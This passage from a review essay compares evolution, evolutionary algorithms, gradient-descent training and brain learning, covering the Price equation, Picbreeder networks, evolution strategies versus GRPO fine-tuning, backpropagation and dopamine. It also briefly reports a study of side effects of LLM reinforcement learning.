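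Grimmer calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative", because it sorts the parts of an algorithm without identifying births, deaths and mutations that could produce them. Frank's noise term, for instance, doesn't come from a theory of drift. Grimmer instead starts with a model population that reproduces asexually, whose fitnesses don't depend on the other members, and whose mutations are random with variance μ² in every direction. He then follows a randomly chosen part of it. If that part has a small enough variance, its mean moves by gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness, with the variance as the learning rate and random noise added. In the simplest case, the noise must satisfy

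noise variance = μ² − (new learning rate − old learning rate)

If μ² is 0.001 and the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.008, the noise must have a variance of 0.003. The learning rate can never rise by more than 0.001 in one step, because a variance can't be negative. Stochastic gradient descent with this noise faithfully simulates an evolving lineage in Grimmer's model, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such noise.

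Grimmer's claim is stronger than Frank's because an algorithm can fail Grimmer's test. Adam fits Frank's law but fails the test, partly because it adds momentum to each step. Grimmer fixes this by stretching the population in the direction of past gradients, which strengthens selection in that direction.

The result still depends on how we describe the population. The parts Grimmer follows don't have to be separate groups of organisms, and he can choose their size and shape at each generation. A single run simulates one such lineage, and many runs, weighted by fitness, are needed to recover the whole population.

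### Carrying results from one field to another

A common form can be useful even without a common mechanism, because a proof that relies only on the form applies to every system that has it. The expected gain from the force f is fᵀMf, where M is the metric. This is never negative if M is positive semidefinite, as every covariance matrix is. So if the performance function stays fixed, and bias and noise are set aside, a small enough step of natural selection, gradient ascent, or Newton's method on a suitable surface will not reduce performance.

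Methods carry over too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation to reinforcement learning, in which a language model becomes more likely to give answers that earn a reward. They treat each pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population, with its probability as its frequency. Its relative fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For any trait that we can score from the text alone, the transmission term is zero, so

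change in average trait = Cov(relative fitness, trait score)

Breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change others. Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues looked for similar side effects in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

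When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess, so the model had nothing to gain by following it. The covariances, added up over training, came within 0.033 of the measured change in each condition.

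They also tracked 15 internal features of another model while training only the layers after the one they measured, so that each feature's response to a given text stayed fixed. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The equation holds by definition, so this result is a good check on the sampling but not evidence for a theory that could have been false. They also needed the model as it was after each step to calculate the relative fitnesses, so they describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not forecast them.

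They also found that features correlated with high rewards before training generally became stronger, while those correlated with low rewards generally became weaker, though this could have turned out differently. A developer could use such correlations as an early warning, as a breeder might, but they don't determine how far a trait will change.

### Learning within a lifetime

Animals learn during their lives, so selection acts on what they become as well as on what they inherit. If they don't pass on what they learn, Frank keeps the same equation but calculates fitness after learning. The force is then the slope of this fitness on the inherited starting values.

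Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in 1987 that trial and error during an individual's life can give selection a slope to follow. In Frank's simplified version of their model, each individual inherits a string of 20 zeros and ones, and only one string brings success. A random string has about a one in a million chance of being right, and all wrong strings do equally badly, so selection can't favour those closer to the target. If each individual also tries random changes to its string during its life, and every digit has a 10 per cent chance of flipping on each try, each additional wrong digit makes success on that try nine times less likely. Strings that start closer to the target then succeed more often, so selection favours them, even though offspring inherit only the original string.

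If individuals pass on what they learn, the changes enter the transmission term of the Price equation. This term has the same form as the change the equation describes, so we can apply the equation again inside it. Each level then has its own metric, force and bias. Frank uses this to describe groups within populations and training procedures in which a fast learning loop feeds its results into a slower one.

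Gradient descent can play the role of either evolution or learning within a lifetime. In model-agnostic meta-learning, an inner loop of gradient descent trains a network on one task. An outer loop, also gradient descent, uses the result to improve the starting parameters, then discards the inner loop's changes to the network. The equation fits a model's training equally well whether we compare training to the evolution of a species or to one animal's lifetime of learning, so its fit doesn't show which comparison we should use in an argument about AI.

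## Do evolved and gradient-trained networks end up alike inside?

One equation can describe two processes that produce very different things. To find out whether evolution and gradient descent produce similar neural networks, researchers can compare the insides of an evolved network and a gradient-trained one whose outputs match. In the experiments so far, networks with almost the same outputs have differed greatly inside, but it is much less clear that the choice between evolution and gradient descent caused the difference.

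### Two ways to draw a skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents and got a new set of variants. Anyone could continue from a picture that someone else had published. Each picture was the output of a small neural network, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the variants by changing the networks' connection weights, adding neurons and connections, and crossing parents.

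These networks draw a picture one pixel at a time, taking each pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre as input and giving its colour as output. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that Picbreeder users had bred to draw a skull and trained a second network to draw the same skull. They rearranged the bred network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, copied that layout, and gave the copy random weights. They then trained the copy with 100,000 steps of gradient descent to match the skull's colours. The two networks' skulls look identical.

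We can picture what a hidden neuron responds to in the same way we draw the output, by running the network on every pixel and colouring each pixel by how active the neuron is. In the bred network, these pictures are orderly. Left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output layer.

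A network can draw a symmetrical picture in two ways. It can compute a bell curve of x, which has the same value at x and −x, and build everything else on that, so one set of weights draws both sides. Or it can use a separate set of weights for each side. Kumar and colleagues call a representation *unified* if it encodes a regularity once and reuses it, and *fractured* if separate pieces do the same job in different places. They call it *factored* if independent features can change separately, and *entangled* if changing one disturbs the others.

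They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture after each change. In the bred skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In a bred apple, a single weight swings the stem around. In the gradient-trained skull, every such change produced a meaningless distortion. So the two skull networks give the same answer to every input but respond differently when their weights are changed, just as bubble sort and selection sort responded differently when someone overwrote a number halfway through.

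These are judgements by eye about three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), though Kumar and colleagues published all the weight changes. They also checked whether the gradient-trained network was orderly in a different set of coordinates. Rotating each layer to its main directions of variation made the neuron pictures only slightly tidier, and varying weights along random directions still distorted the skull. Networks with a more standard type of neuron also looked fractured.

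### Does the difference matter?

Even if both networks draw a perfect skull, how they do it may matter when training continues. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tests what happens then. Catastrophic forgetting is a network's tendency to lose old abilities as it learns something new.

Their simplest example is the function y = |x|. They built a network by hand that computes

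|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and passes the sum on to later layers, where a single weight can change the slope on both sides. They then trained it only on positive values of x, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and back again, 20 times. The hand-built network got only slightly worse at negative values, while networks that had learned the function by gradient descent forgot them much faster.

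Picbreeder networks showed the same advantage. Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds of network on one region of a picture for 30 rounds, for example to open and close the skull's mouth. The rest of the Picbreeder skull stayed intact, while the gradient-trained skull deteriorated, even though the researchers had searched for the gradient-trained design that forgot least. But both networks forgot badly when the new pattern was an X painted across one side of the skull, because a unified representation helps only with changes that fit it.

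Most of the new pictures came from varying a weight in the bred network, which might have given it an unfair advantage. So Lehman and Stanley had an image-editing model produce a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The bred network still forgot less on both, although not every edited picture they tried worked equally well.

### Is gradient descent to blame?

The Picbreeder comparison changes much more than the optimizer. People chose the parents, and people tend to like symmetry. They had no fixed target and could keep a picture because it was interesting, whereas gradient descent had the finished skull as its target from the first step. NEAT also started with tiny networks and added to them gradually. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, long before there was a skull, and later pictures inherited it.

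An earlier experiment separates some of these causes. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) kept Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm but replaced the people with a program that selected networks by how closely their pictures resembled a target. The targets were six pictures that the same algorithm had already produced, five of them more elaborate than the first. Each run lasted up to 30,000 generations of 150 networks.

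| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average connections in successful runs | Connections in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 57 |

Picbreeder users had reached the skull in 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley explain the program's failures by noting that the skull's ancestors include a crescent and a dish, which a program selecting for resemblance to a skull would discard. When the program succeeded, it did so by adding small pieces that each slightly improved the resemblance, which made the networks larger.

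Evolution with a fixed target therefore also seems to produce untidy networks, and Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the lack of a fixed target mattered more than NEAT. The evidence is indirect, because a large network isn't necessarily a fractured one, and NEAT keeps adding structure, so a run of thousands of generations will probably end with a larger network anyway. When Kumar and colleagues wrote, there was no established method for the opposite combination, gradient descent with no fixed target.

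A later study, whose authors include Lehman and Stanley, kept both gradient descent and the fixed target, and changed only what the training rewarded. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, introduced "unified factored organizers". An organizer is an autoencoder, a second network that squeezes a pattern into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The main network is trained to minimise

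error on the task + λ × the autoencoder's rebuilding error

where λ sets the strength of the added term. A symmetrical or otherwise regular pattern is easier to rebuild from a few numbers, so the added term favours regular activations. In one version, the autoencoder receives a single neuron's activations for all 65,536 pixels and squeezes them into two numbers. In another, it receives a whole layer's activations for one pixel and squeezes them into four.

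Sheppard and colleagues take two precautions to keep the main network from satisfying the added term too easily. They rescale the activations so that shrinking them doesn't reduce the rebuilding error, and they train the autoencoder only on the activations it already rebuilds best. If it learned from all of them, it would adapt to the irregular ones and stop pushing the main network to change them.

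With this term, gradient descent produced butterfly networks whose hidden neurons were visibly more regular and more often symmetrical. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The single-neuron version also produced many duplicate neurons. A unified representation encodes each regularity only once, so a regular representation is not always unified.

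Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether the term helps a small transformer learn division modulo 97, where x/y is the number z for which y × z leaves remainder x when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98. They trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. On such tasks, a network often solves all the training problems early but fails on new ones until much later, a delay known as grokking. The table gives the median number of training steps before the network solved 99 per cent of the new problems. Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks the weights, already shortens the delay.

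| What the autoencoder had to rebuild | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Single neurons | 48,000 | Only 1 run in 8 succeeded |
| Whole layers of neurons | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| Single attention links | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| Whole layers of attention links | 13,000 | 16,000 |

Measured in training steps, the fastest version was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone, and 114 times faster than ordinary training when neither used weight decay, though two of its eight runs without weight decay never succeeded. Each step takes more computing time because the autoencoder also has to run and learn.

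An untrained autoencoder with random weights also helped in some cases. With whole layers of attention links, it cut the delay from 98,000 steps to 33,000. Some of the gain therefore comes from forcing activations to vary in only a few ways, rather than a learned model of what regular activations look like. The speedups are good evidence that the added term helps networks generalise, but weaker evidence that it gives them the kind of representation found in Picbreeder.

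Still, the butterflies make it hard to blame gradient descent itself for fractured representations. An ordinary loss function measures only the output, so it doesn't distinguish a tidy network from an untidy one that draws the same picture. Lehman and Stanley also reduced forgetting in gradient-trained networks by rewarding them for matching the distances between activations in a unified network. Kumar and colleagues limited their claim to "conventional" gradient descent, with a fixed design and a single target. "Evolved" is a poor causal variable here because, like total cholesterol, it combines several things that may have different effects.

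### Fine-tuning one language model in two ways

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) reduced the differences between the two methods by starting both from the same network, the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on four tasks in turn: an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, mathematics problems, chemistry questions and yes-or-no questions about a text. Each task had 200 training examples.

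At each step, their evolution strategy tried 30 copies of the model, with random noise added to every weight, and moved the model towards the better copies. The gradient-based method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train language models. It samples several answers to each question (eight here), compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses the gradient to make the better answers more likely. Hoy and colleagues switched off an optional penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, so the penalty can't explain their results.

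| | Original model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy after training on it alone | 20.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Size of weight change after Countdown | – | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Size of weight change after all four tasks | – | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) after all four tasks | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) after all four tasks | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

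The evolution strategy and GRPO reached nearly the same accuracy on Countdown, but the evolution strategy changed the weights 87 times as much, and the ratio reached 107 after the second task. It also changed almost all of the weights, whereas GRPO left about 88 per cent of them practically untouched. General knowledge fell under the evolution strategy and rose slightly under GRPO, while the ability to follow instructions rose under the evolution strategy and fell under GRPO.

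The two solutions are far apart, but no region of bad solutions separates them. Hoy and colleagues averaged the weights of the two final models in different proportions. The mixtures' accuracy on the trained tasks stayed close to that of the two models or exceeded it, whereas mixtures in a region of bad solutions would have performed poorly.

### A random walk through four billion weights

The explanation is that most changes to the model's weights have almost no effect on the task. If a change doesn't affect the reward, a gradient method has no slope to follow and leaves that direction alone. An evolution strategy still moves a little, because 30 random nudges rarely cancel out exactly. The leftover movement is as likely to go one way as the other, so over many steps the model wanders. Its expected squared distance from the start is

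α² × T × d / N

where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about four billion weights, this gives 7,500, and the square root is about 87. After all four tasks T is 400, which doubles the distance to about 173. These are almost exactly the distances that Hoy and colleagues measured.

The random walk also explains why the mixtures worked, since most of the difference between the two models lies in directions that don't matter for the trained tasks. A direction that doesn't matter for Countdown may still matter for other tasks, though. When Hoy and colleagues moved the original model in purely random directions, its scores on other tests declined much as they did along the evolution strategy's path. Moving the same distance along GRPO's path lowered the scores more, so GRPO's advantage came from how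 little it had to move the model.

The side effects varied a lot between runs. Hoy and colleagues trained with three random seeds and measured how far the model's answer probabilities shifted on each task. The average shift on the other tasks was 0.53 times the shift on the trained task under the evolution strategy, and 0.23 times under GRPO. The standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.11, so three runs are too few to estimate the size of the gap reliably. A repeat with a Llama model, using one seed, gave a similar result. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent over the next three tasks under the evolution strategy, and rose from 37.8 to 40.3 per cent under GRPO.

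### Conflicting results on forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, had found a similar contrast in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained it on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Under the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy had nearly levelled off by 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO had.

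Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes. Their own evidence is a correlation from one old ability, but the later test with random directions supports the explanation. Further training would keep adding to the random walk even after the model had stopped improving on Countdown, which fits the continued decline.

Both groups disagree in part with Xin Qiu and colleagues, who revived interest in evolution strategies for large language models in 2025. Abdi and colleagues report that Qiu's group found evolution strategies clearly better than GRPO on Countdown. In experiments by Abdi's group, GRPO scored higher, by 56.4 to 53.0 per cent on the Qwen model and 37.6 to 15.2 per cent on a small Llama model. Abdi's group suggests that the results may differ because the two groups implemented GRPO, chose its settings or scored the answers differently.

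The other disagreement is about side effects. According to Hoy and colleagues, Qiu's group found that evolution strategies shifted a model's answers less than GRPO did when the group trained it to be concise, but that result concerned a single task. Hoy and colleagues found the same on Countdown, where the evolution strategy shifted the answers by 0.21 on their scale and GRPO by 0.38. But when they trained on mathematics, the answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 on average under the evolution strategy and by 0.01 under GRPO. These findings may be compatible, because the first two concern the task being trained and the third concerns tasks that weren't.

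### Which differences count?

We can treat the two fine-tuned Qwen models as alike if we only want to predict their Countdown scores, but that description is too coarse to show what else the training changed. Comparing the models weight by weight is too fine for many purposes, because they would look completely different even though most of the differences don't affect the trained tasks. A more useful description separates the directions in weight space that affect the outcome in question from those that don't, and these directions differ between Countdown and MMLU.

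The two skull networks need a different kind of comparison from the fine-tuned models, because they produce nearly the same output for every input and testing those outputs would reveal little. A broader description of function would be enough to distinguish the fine-tuned models, which behave differently on other tests. For the skull networks, internal organisation matters when predicting what will happen if the weights change or training continues.

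### How close are these methods to biological evolution?

Picbreeder has inheritance, mutation and crossing, but its users decided which networks reproduced, so it resembles the breeding of dogs or foxes more than natural selection. Woolley and Stanley liken it to natural evolution because neither has a target, writing that "Nature has no final objective". Evolution doesn't aim at any particular organ or species, but natural selection favours reproductive success in every generation, while Picbreeder users could favour whatever they found appealing. Kumar and colleagues compare the early appearance of symmetry in the skull's ancestry to that of two-sided bodies in flatworms. The comparison illustrates how later forms can build on earlier ones, but it isn't evidence that evolved brains have unified representations.

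The evolution strategies are less like biological evolution. They follow a fixed reward, discard all 30 copies after each step, and merge the results into a single successor. They also started with a language model that gradient descent had already trained. Hoy and colleagues therefore compared two ways of adjusting a gradient-trained network, rather than an evolved network with a gradient-trained one.

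The closest biological parallel may be genetic drift. Genes with no effect on fitness drift in a population much as weights with no effect on the reward drift in the model. In both cases, the typical random step shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of individuals or copies. Hoy and colleagues note that researchers have found similar random-walk behaviour in the evolution of influenza. This parallel covers only changes that selection doesn't act on, so it isn't evidence about whether selection and gradient descent build similar mechanisms for the things they do favour.

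## Does the brain learn in the way neural networks are trained?

Human learning and the training of neural networks both work largely by changing the strength of connections. How alike they are depends on which of Marr's levels we compare them at. This section covers only training, not in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a pattern from its prompt.

### Anything that improves can be said to follow a gradient

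At the functional level, two learners count as the same if they get better at the same thing. Gradient descent reduces a loss that developers have written down, but nobody has a formula for what the brain reduces. Someone learning tennis may be correcting errors, seeking praise and saving effort all at once. The safest claim is that both kinds of learning reduce some error or raise some reward.

In 2023 Blake Richards and Konrad Körding argued in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients* that this alone implies a link to gradients. For small changes to the connections,

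change in loss ≈ sum over connections of (slope of the loss × change in strength)

If learning reduces the loss, this sum is negative, so the changes must point at least partly downhill. Richards and Körding conclude that any plasticity that reliably improves performance must correlate with a gradient. They don't claim that the brain calculates the gradient exactly. Ghosh, Körding and Richards (2022) consider that unlikely and suggest in *Approximate gradient descent and the brain* that the brain may approximate it.

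Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove this argument as a theorem in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*. If a small change reduces the loss, we can always write it as a metric multiplied by the downhill slope, which is the M f of the Price equation. Suppose only the first of two synapses affects the error, so the downhill slope is (1, 0), and a learning rule changes the synapses by (1, 2). Most of the change goes to the synapse that has no effect on the error. But a metric with the rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), so the rule counts as gradient descent under that metric. The theorem also covers learning in which the loss sometimes rises, as long as it falls over some longer period.

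This shows very little about how the brain learns. Half of all small changes point at least slightly downhill, so a learner that tried changes at random and kept the helpful ones would also satisfy the theorem. It is more informative to measure how closely the changes follow the gradient. In a network with a million weights, a random change that helps typically reduces the loss by less than a thousandth as much as an equally large step straight downhill. A big brain that learns quickly probably does much better than random changes would.

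Shoji and colleagues propose grading the likeness by how unevenly the metric has to stretch different directions. A rule that always points straight downhill needs no stretching. A rule that is 30 degrees off needs a metric that stretches some directions at least 3 times as much as others. For the rule in the example, which is 63 degrees off, the minimum ratio is 18.

### Backpropagation with two weights

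Two learners count as the same at the algorithmic level if they work out their changes by corresponding steps, so that interfering with a step in one has the same effect as interfering with the matching step in the other. Most neural networks work out their changes by backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate the gradient. For example, a network might have one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with a first weight of 2 and a second of 3. The input is 1 and the output should be 5.

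1. Run the network forwards. The hidden neuron's activity is 1 × 2 = 2, and the output is 2 × 3 = 6.
2. Find the error, which is 6 − 5 = 1. The loss is half the error squared.
3. Multiply the error by the hidden activity to get the slope for the second weight, 1 × 2 = 2.
4. Send the error back through the second weight, which gives the hidden neuron an error of 1 × 3 = 3.
5. Multiply this by the input to get the slope for the first weight, 3 × 1 = 3.
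6. Subtract a small multiple of each slope from its weight. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 1.85 and 2.9.

The output is now 5.365, so the error has fallen by almost two-thirds. In a deeper network, the program repeats steps 4 and 5 for each earlier layer.

Brains seem unable to do exactly this. Step 4 uses the second weight in reverse, but signals normally cross a synapse in only one direction. The brain would need a separate return connection of the same strength, and would have to keep the two equal as both changed. Steps 3 and 5 also need the activities from the forward run, so the brain would have to store them until the error arrives. A computer can run the network and train it at separate times, but an animal keeps seeing and moving while it learns. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, which presents a model of the cortex,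 adds that learning signals strongly influence the activity of real neurons. In backpropagation, these signals change only the weights, not the activity.

### Learning without an exact copy

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the return connections don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights. If the return weight in the example is 1 instead of 3, the hidden neuron's error is 1, the first weight falls to 1.95 and the output becomes 5.655. This improves the output less than a matching weight would, but in larger networks the forward weights gradually adjust to make the random feedback more useful. When Shoji and colleagues trained a small network this way to recognise handwritten digits, the loss sometimes rose from one step to the next but fell on average. By their theorem, feedback alignment therefore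 counts as gradient descent under some metric, even though its fourth step differs from backpropagation's.

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate neurons signal the errors in these predictions. During learning, the network holds the input and the correct output fixed while the activity in between settles to the values that minimize the total squared error. The weights change only after this activity has settled. The calculation uses only signals available near each synapse. It requires equal forward and return weights, but weights that start equal stay equal because both change by the same amount.

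Researchers used to treat this settling as a side effect and looked for ways to suppress it, so that predictive coding would approximate backpropagation more closely. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that the settling is an advantage. They call the principle "prospective configuration", because the neurons first take on the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity the normal response.

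Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose one hidden neuron links the sight to both expectations, and all the weights and activities are 1. Backpropagation reduces both the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound and the weight from the sight to the hidden neuron, so the bear also expects a weaker smell of salmon next time. In prospective configuration, the hidden activity first settles at ⅔. At that level the network predicts too weak a smell, so the weight from the hidden neuron to the smell rises and offsets most of the drop in the expected smell. The table uses step sizes that reduce the expectation of sound by about the same amount under both methods.

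| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| What the bear found | 0 | 1 |

The same neurons and connections in a predictive coding network can run either algorithm, depending on when the weights change. If the weights change during the first few steps of settling, the result is equivalent to backpropagation, and if they change after the activity has settled, it is prospective configuration.

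### Which of them matches people and animals?

Song and colleagues tested both algorithms against an existing experiment on movement. People moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. After a period with no pushes, some people did a single trial that combined the red background with the push previously paired with blue. The experimenters then measured whether this trial had changed how people compensated on the blue background.

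In a small network trained by backpropagation, what the network has learned about blue should not change, because the blue input is off during that trial. In prospective configuration, the familiar push partly activates the hidden neuron that represents the blue situation, so the network learns about blue even though the blue input is off. People's compensation on blue did change, and it changed more than it did after a trial that showed blue with the wrong push. Larger networks gave the same result as the small one.

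The other test used brain scans of people choosing between two options, one of which became less likely to be rewarded whenever the other became more likely. When a person switched options after an unrewarded choice, a signal of expected reward rose, so the failure of one option had apparently raised the value of the other. Prospective configuration reproduced this rise, but backpropagation did not.

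These results count against backpropagation in the networks that Song and colleagues simulated. They are weaker evidence that the brain uses prospective configuration, because the experiments came before the theory. Other researchers had also already explained the data with statistical models in which people infer which situation they are in. A network trained by backpropagation might also reproduce the data if it had some other way to make that inference.

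*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a model that can learn in two ways, and leaves open which one the brain uses. The model's error signal is adjustable. Learning resembles backpropagation when the signal is weak, but when it is strong, the neurons' activity first moves towards a target. Measuring how far neurons' activity shifts before their synapses change could therefore help to distinguish the two.

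A good fit to a network trained by gradient descent doesn't settle whether the brain learns that way either. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, also from 2026, used gradient descent to model how training monkeys on objects changed a brain area that helps them recognise objects. The model predicted the changes, but the researchers say that gradient descent "may not mirror biological learning mechanisms". They used it to work out how a network *should* change to do the task better. This is a match at the functional level, and several of the algorithms above might produce it.

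### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

The best-known claim of a match at the algorithmic level concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release when animals receive rewards. Temporal-difference learning is a method from computer science for predicting future reward. It compares successive predictions:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V is the total reward the learner expects from a situation onwards, r is the reward that has just arrived, and γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If the error δ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the learner raises V(now) by a fraction of δ.

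Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the juice is a surprise, so δ is 1 when it arrives. After training, the light has a value of 1. Nothing predicts the light, so δ is now 1 when it appears and 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't come, δ is −1.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons at first fired in response to unexpected juice. With training, they came to fire in response to the signal that predicted the juice, and they fell briefly silent when expected juice didn't arrive. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, call the correspondence between dopamine activity and reward prediction errors "exceptional". *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that switching dopamine neurons on and off with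 light affected learning in later experiments.

Even a perfect match would not show that the brain uses backpropagation, because temporal-difference learning can work with a simple list of situations and their values. The error δ is also a single number, which can signal to the whole brain that something went well but not which synapses contributed.

### A rival explanation of the same signal

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine does something else. In their theory, an animal that receives a reward looks back and asks what came before it. It then converts the answer into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

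P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

If a tone came before every reward, but there were twice as many tones as rewards, half of the tones led to a reward. The ANCCR theory says that dopamine signals whether an event's cause is worth learning. Simulations of ANCCR agree with most of the classic findings, so we can't use those findings to decide between ANCCR and competing theories.

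Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven mouse experiments for which the theories make different predictions. In the simplest, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should be largest at first and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. ANCCR predicts that the response will grow, and it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to discover that they liked sugar.

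In another test, the sugar came 3 seconds after a tone, and some tones sounded before the sugar from an earlier tone had arrived. The dopamine response to these tones was positive but smaller than usual, as ANCCR predicts. The tested version of temporal-difference learning predicts a dip, because in that model the second tone restarts the wait.

Some of the disagreement is about variables, because temporal-difference learning makes no prediction until someone specifies which situations the animal distinguishes. When Jeong and colleagues added unannounced rewards between trials, the dopamine response to the tone became weaker. A model that covers only the time from tone to sugar doesn't predict this, but it can if it also assigns a value to the time between trials. The extra rewards make that time more valuable, so the tone is less of an improvement.

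Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, made this test more informative by adding a condition in which another cue announced the extra rewards. Unannounced extra rewards weakened the response to the original cue, but announced ones did not. If the animal learned only by looking back from each reward, both kinds should weaken the response, because in both cases the original cue comes before a smaller share of the rewards. In a related conference abstract, *Temporal difference learning models explain behavior and dopamine during contingency degradation* (2025), the same group concludes that the older theory can account for the results.

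*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replied in defense of ANCCR that mice may come to treat two cues as one if both signal the same reward. Every signaled reward would then still follow "the cue", which would protect the original association. If so, what the mice learn about one cue should carry over to the other.

### Ten times fewer rewards, the same amount of learning

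A study from the laboratory that proposed ANCCR contrasts more directly with how networks are trained. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught groups of mice that a short tone predicts sugar, varying only the time between trials. They counted the trials before a mouse began to lick in response to the tone.

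| Seconds between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 176 | 88 |
| 60 | 94 | 94 |
| 300 | 16.7 | 84 |
| 600 | 8.8 | 88 |
| 3,600 | 3.6 | 216 |

When trials were up to ten minutes apart, the mice needed about the same total time to learn, even with nine out of ten trials removed. This rule did not hold when trials were an hour apart, where it predicts that 1.3 trials should be enough.

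The number of trials in a day didn't explain the result. Mice with one-minute gaps and only six trials a day learned no faster per trial than mice with the same gaps and fifty trials. The number of sounds didn't explain it either, since the ten-minute group still learned quickly with extra tones that predicted nothing.

ANCCR predicts this pattern because, in that model, the animal updates its association at each reward. When rewards are rarer, each must count for more for the animal to draw on the same stretch of past experience. The standard temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tested did not reproduce the pattern. When they added a rule by hand that scaled the model's learning rate by the time between rewards, it fitted the behaviour approximately, though still less well than ANCCR.

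In ordinary gradient descent on a network, the size of a step doesn't depend on the time since the last example either, and removing nine-tenths of the examples normally reduces learning. A developer could not use the results from mice to predict how much a network learns from each example, even if dopamine turned out to carry a prediction error.

Other experiments suggest that "reward prediction error" describes the signal too narrowly. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats and found that it also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animals. Nearly all of these results fit the claim that dopamine helps animals learn which events go together, but the claim that it is the δ of one particular equation is much more doubtful.

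### Synapses and matrix arithmetic

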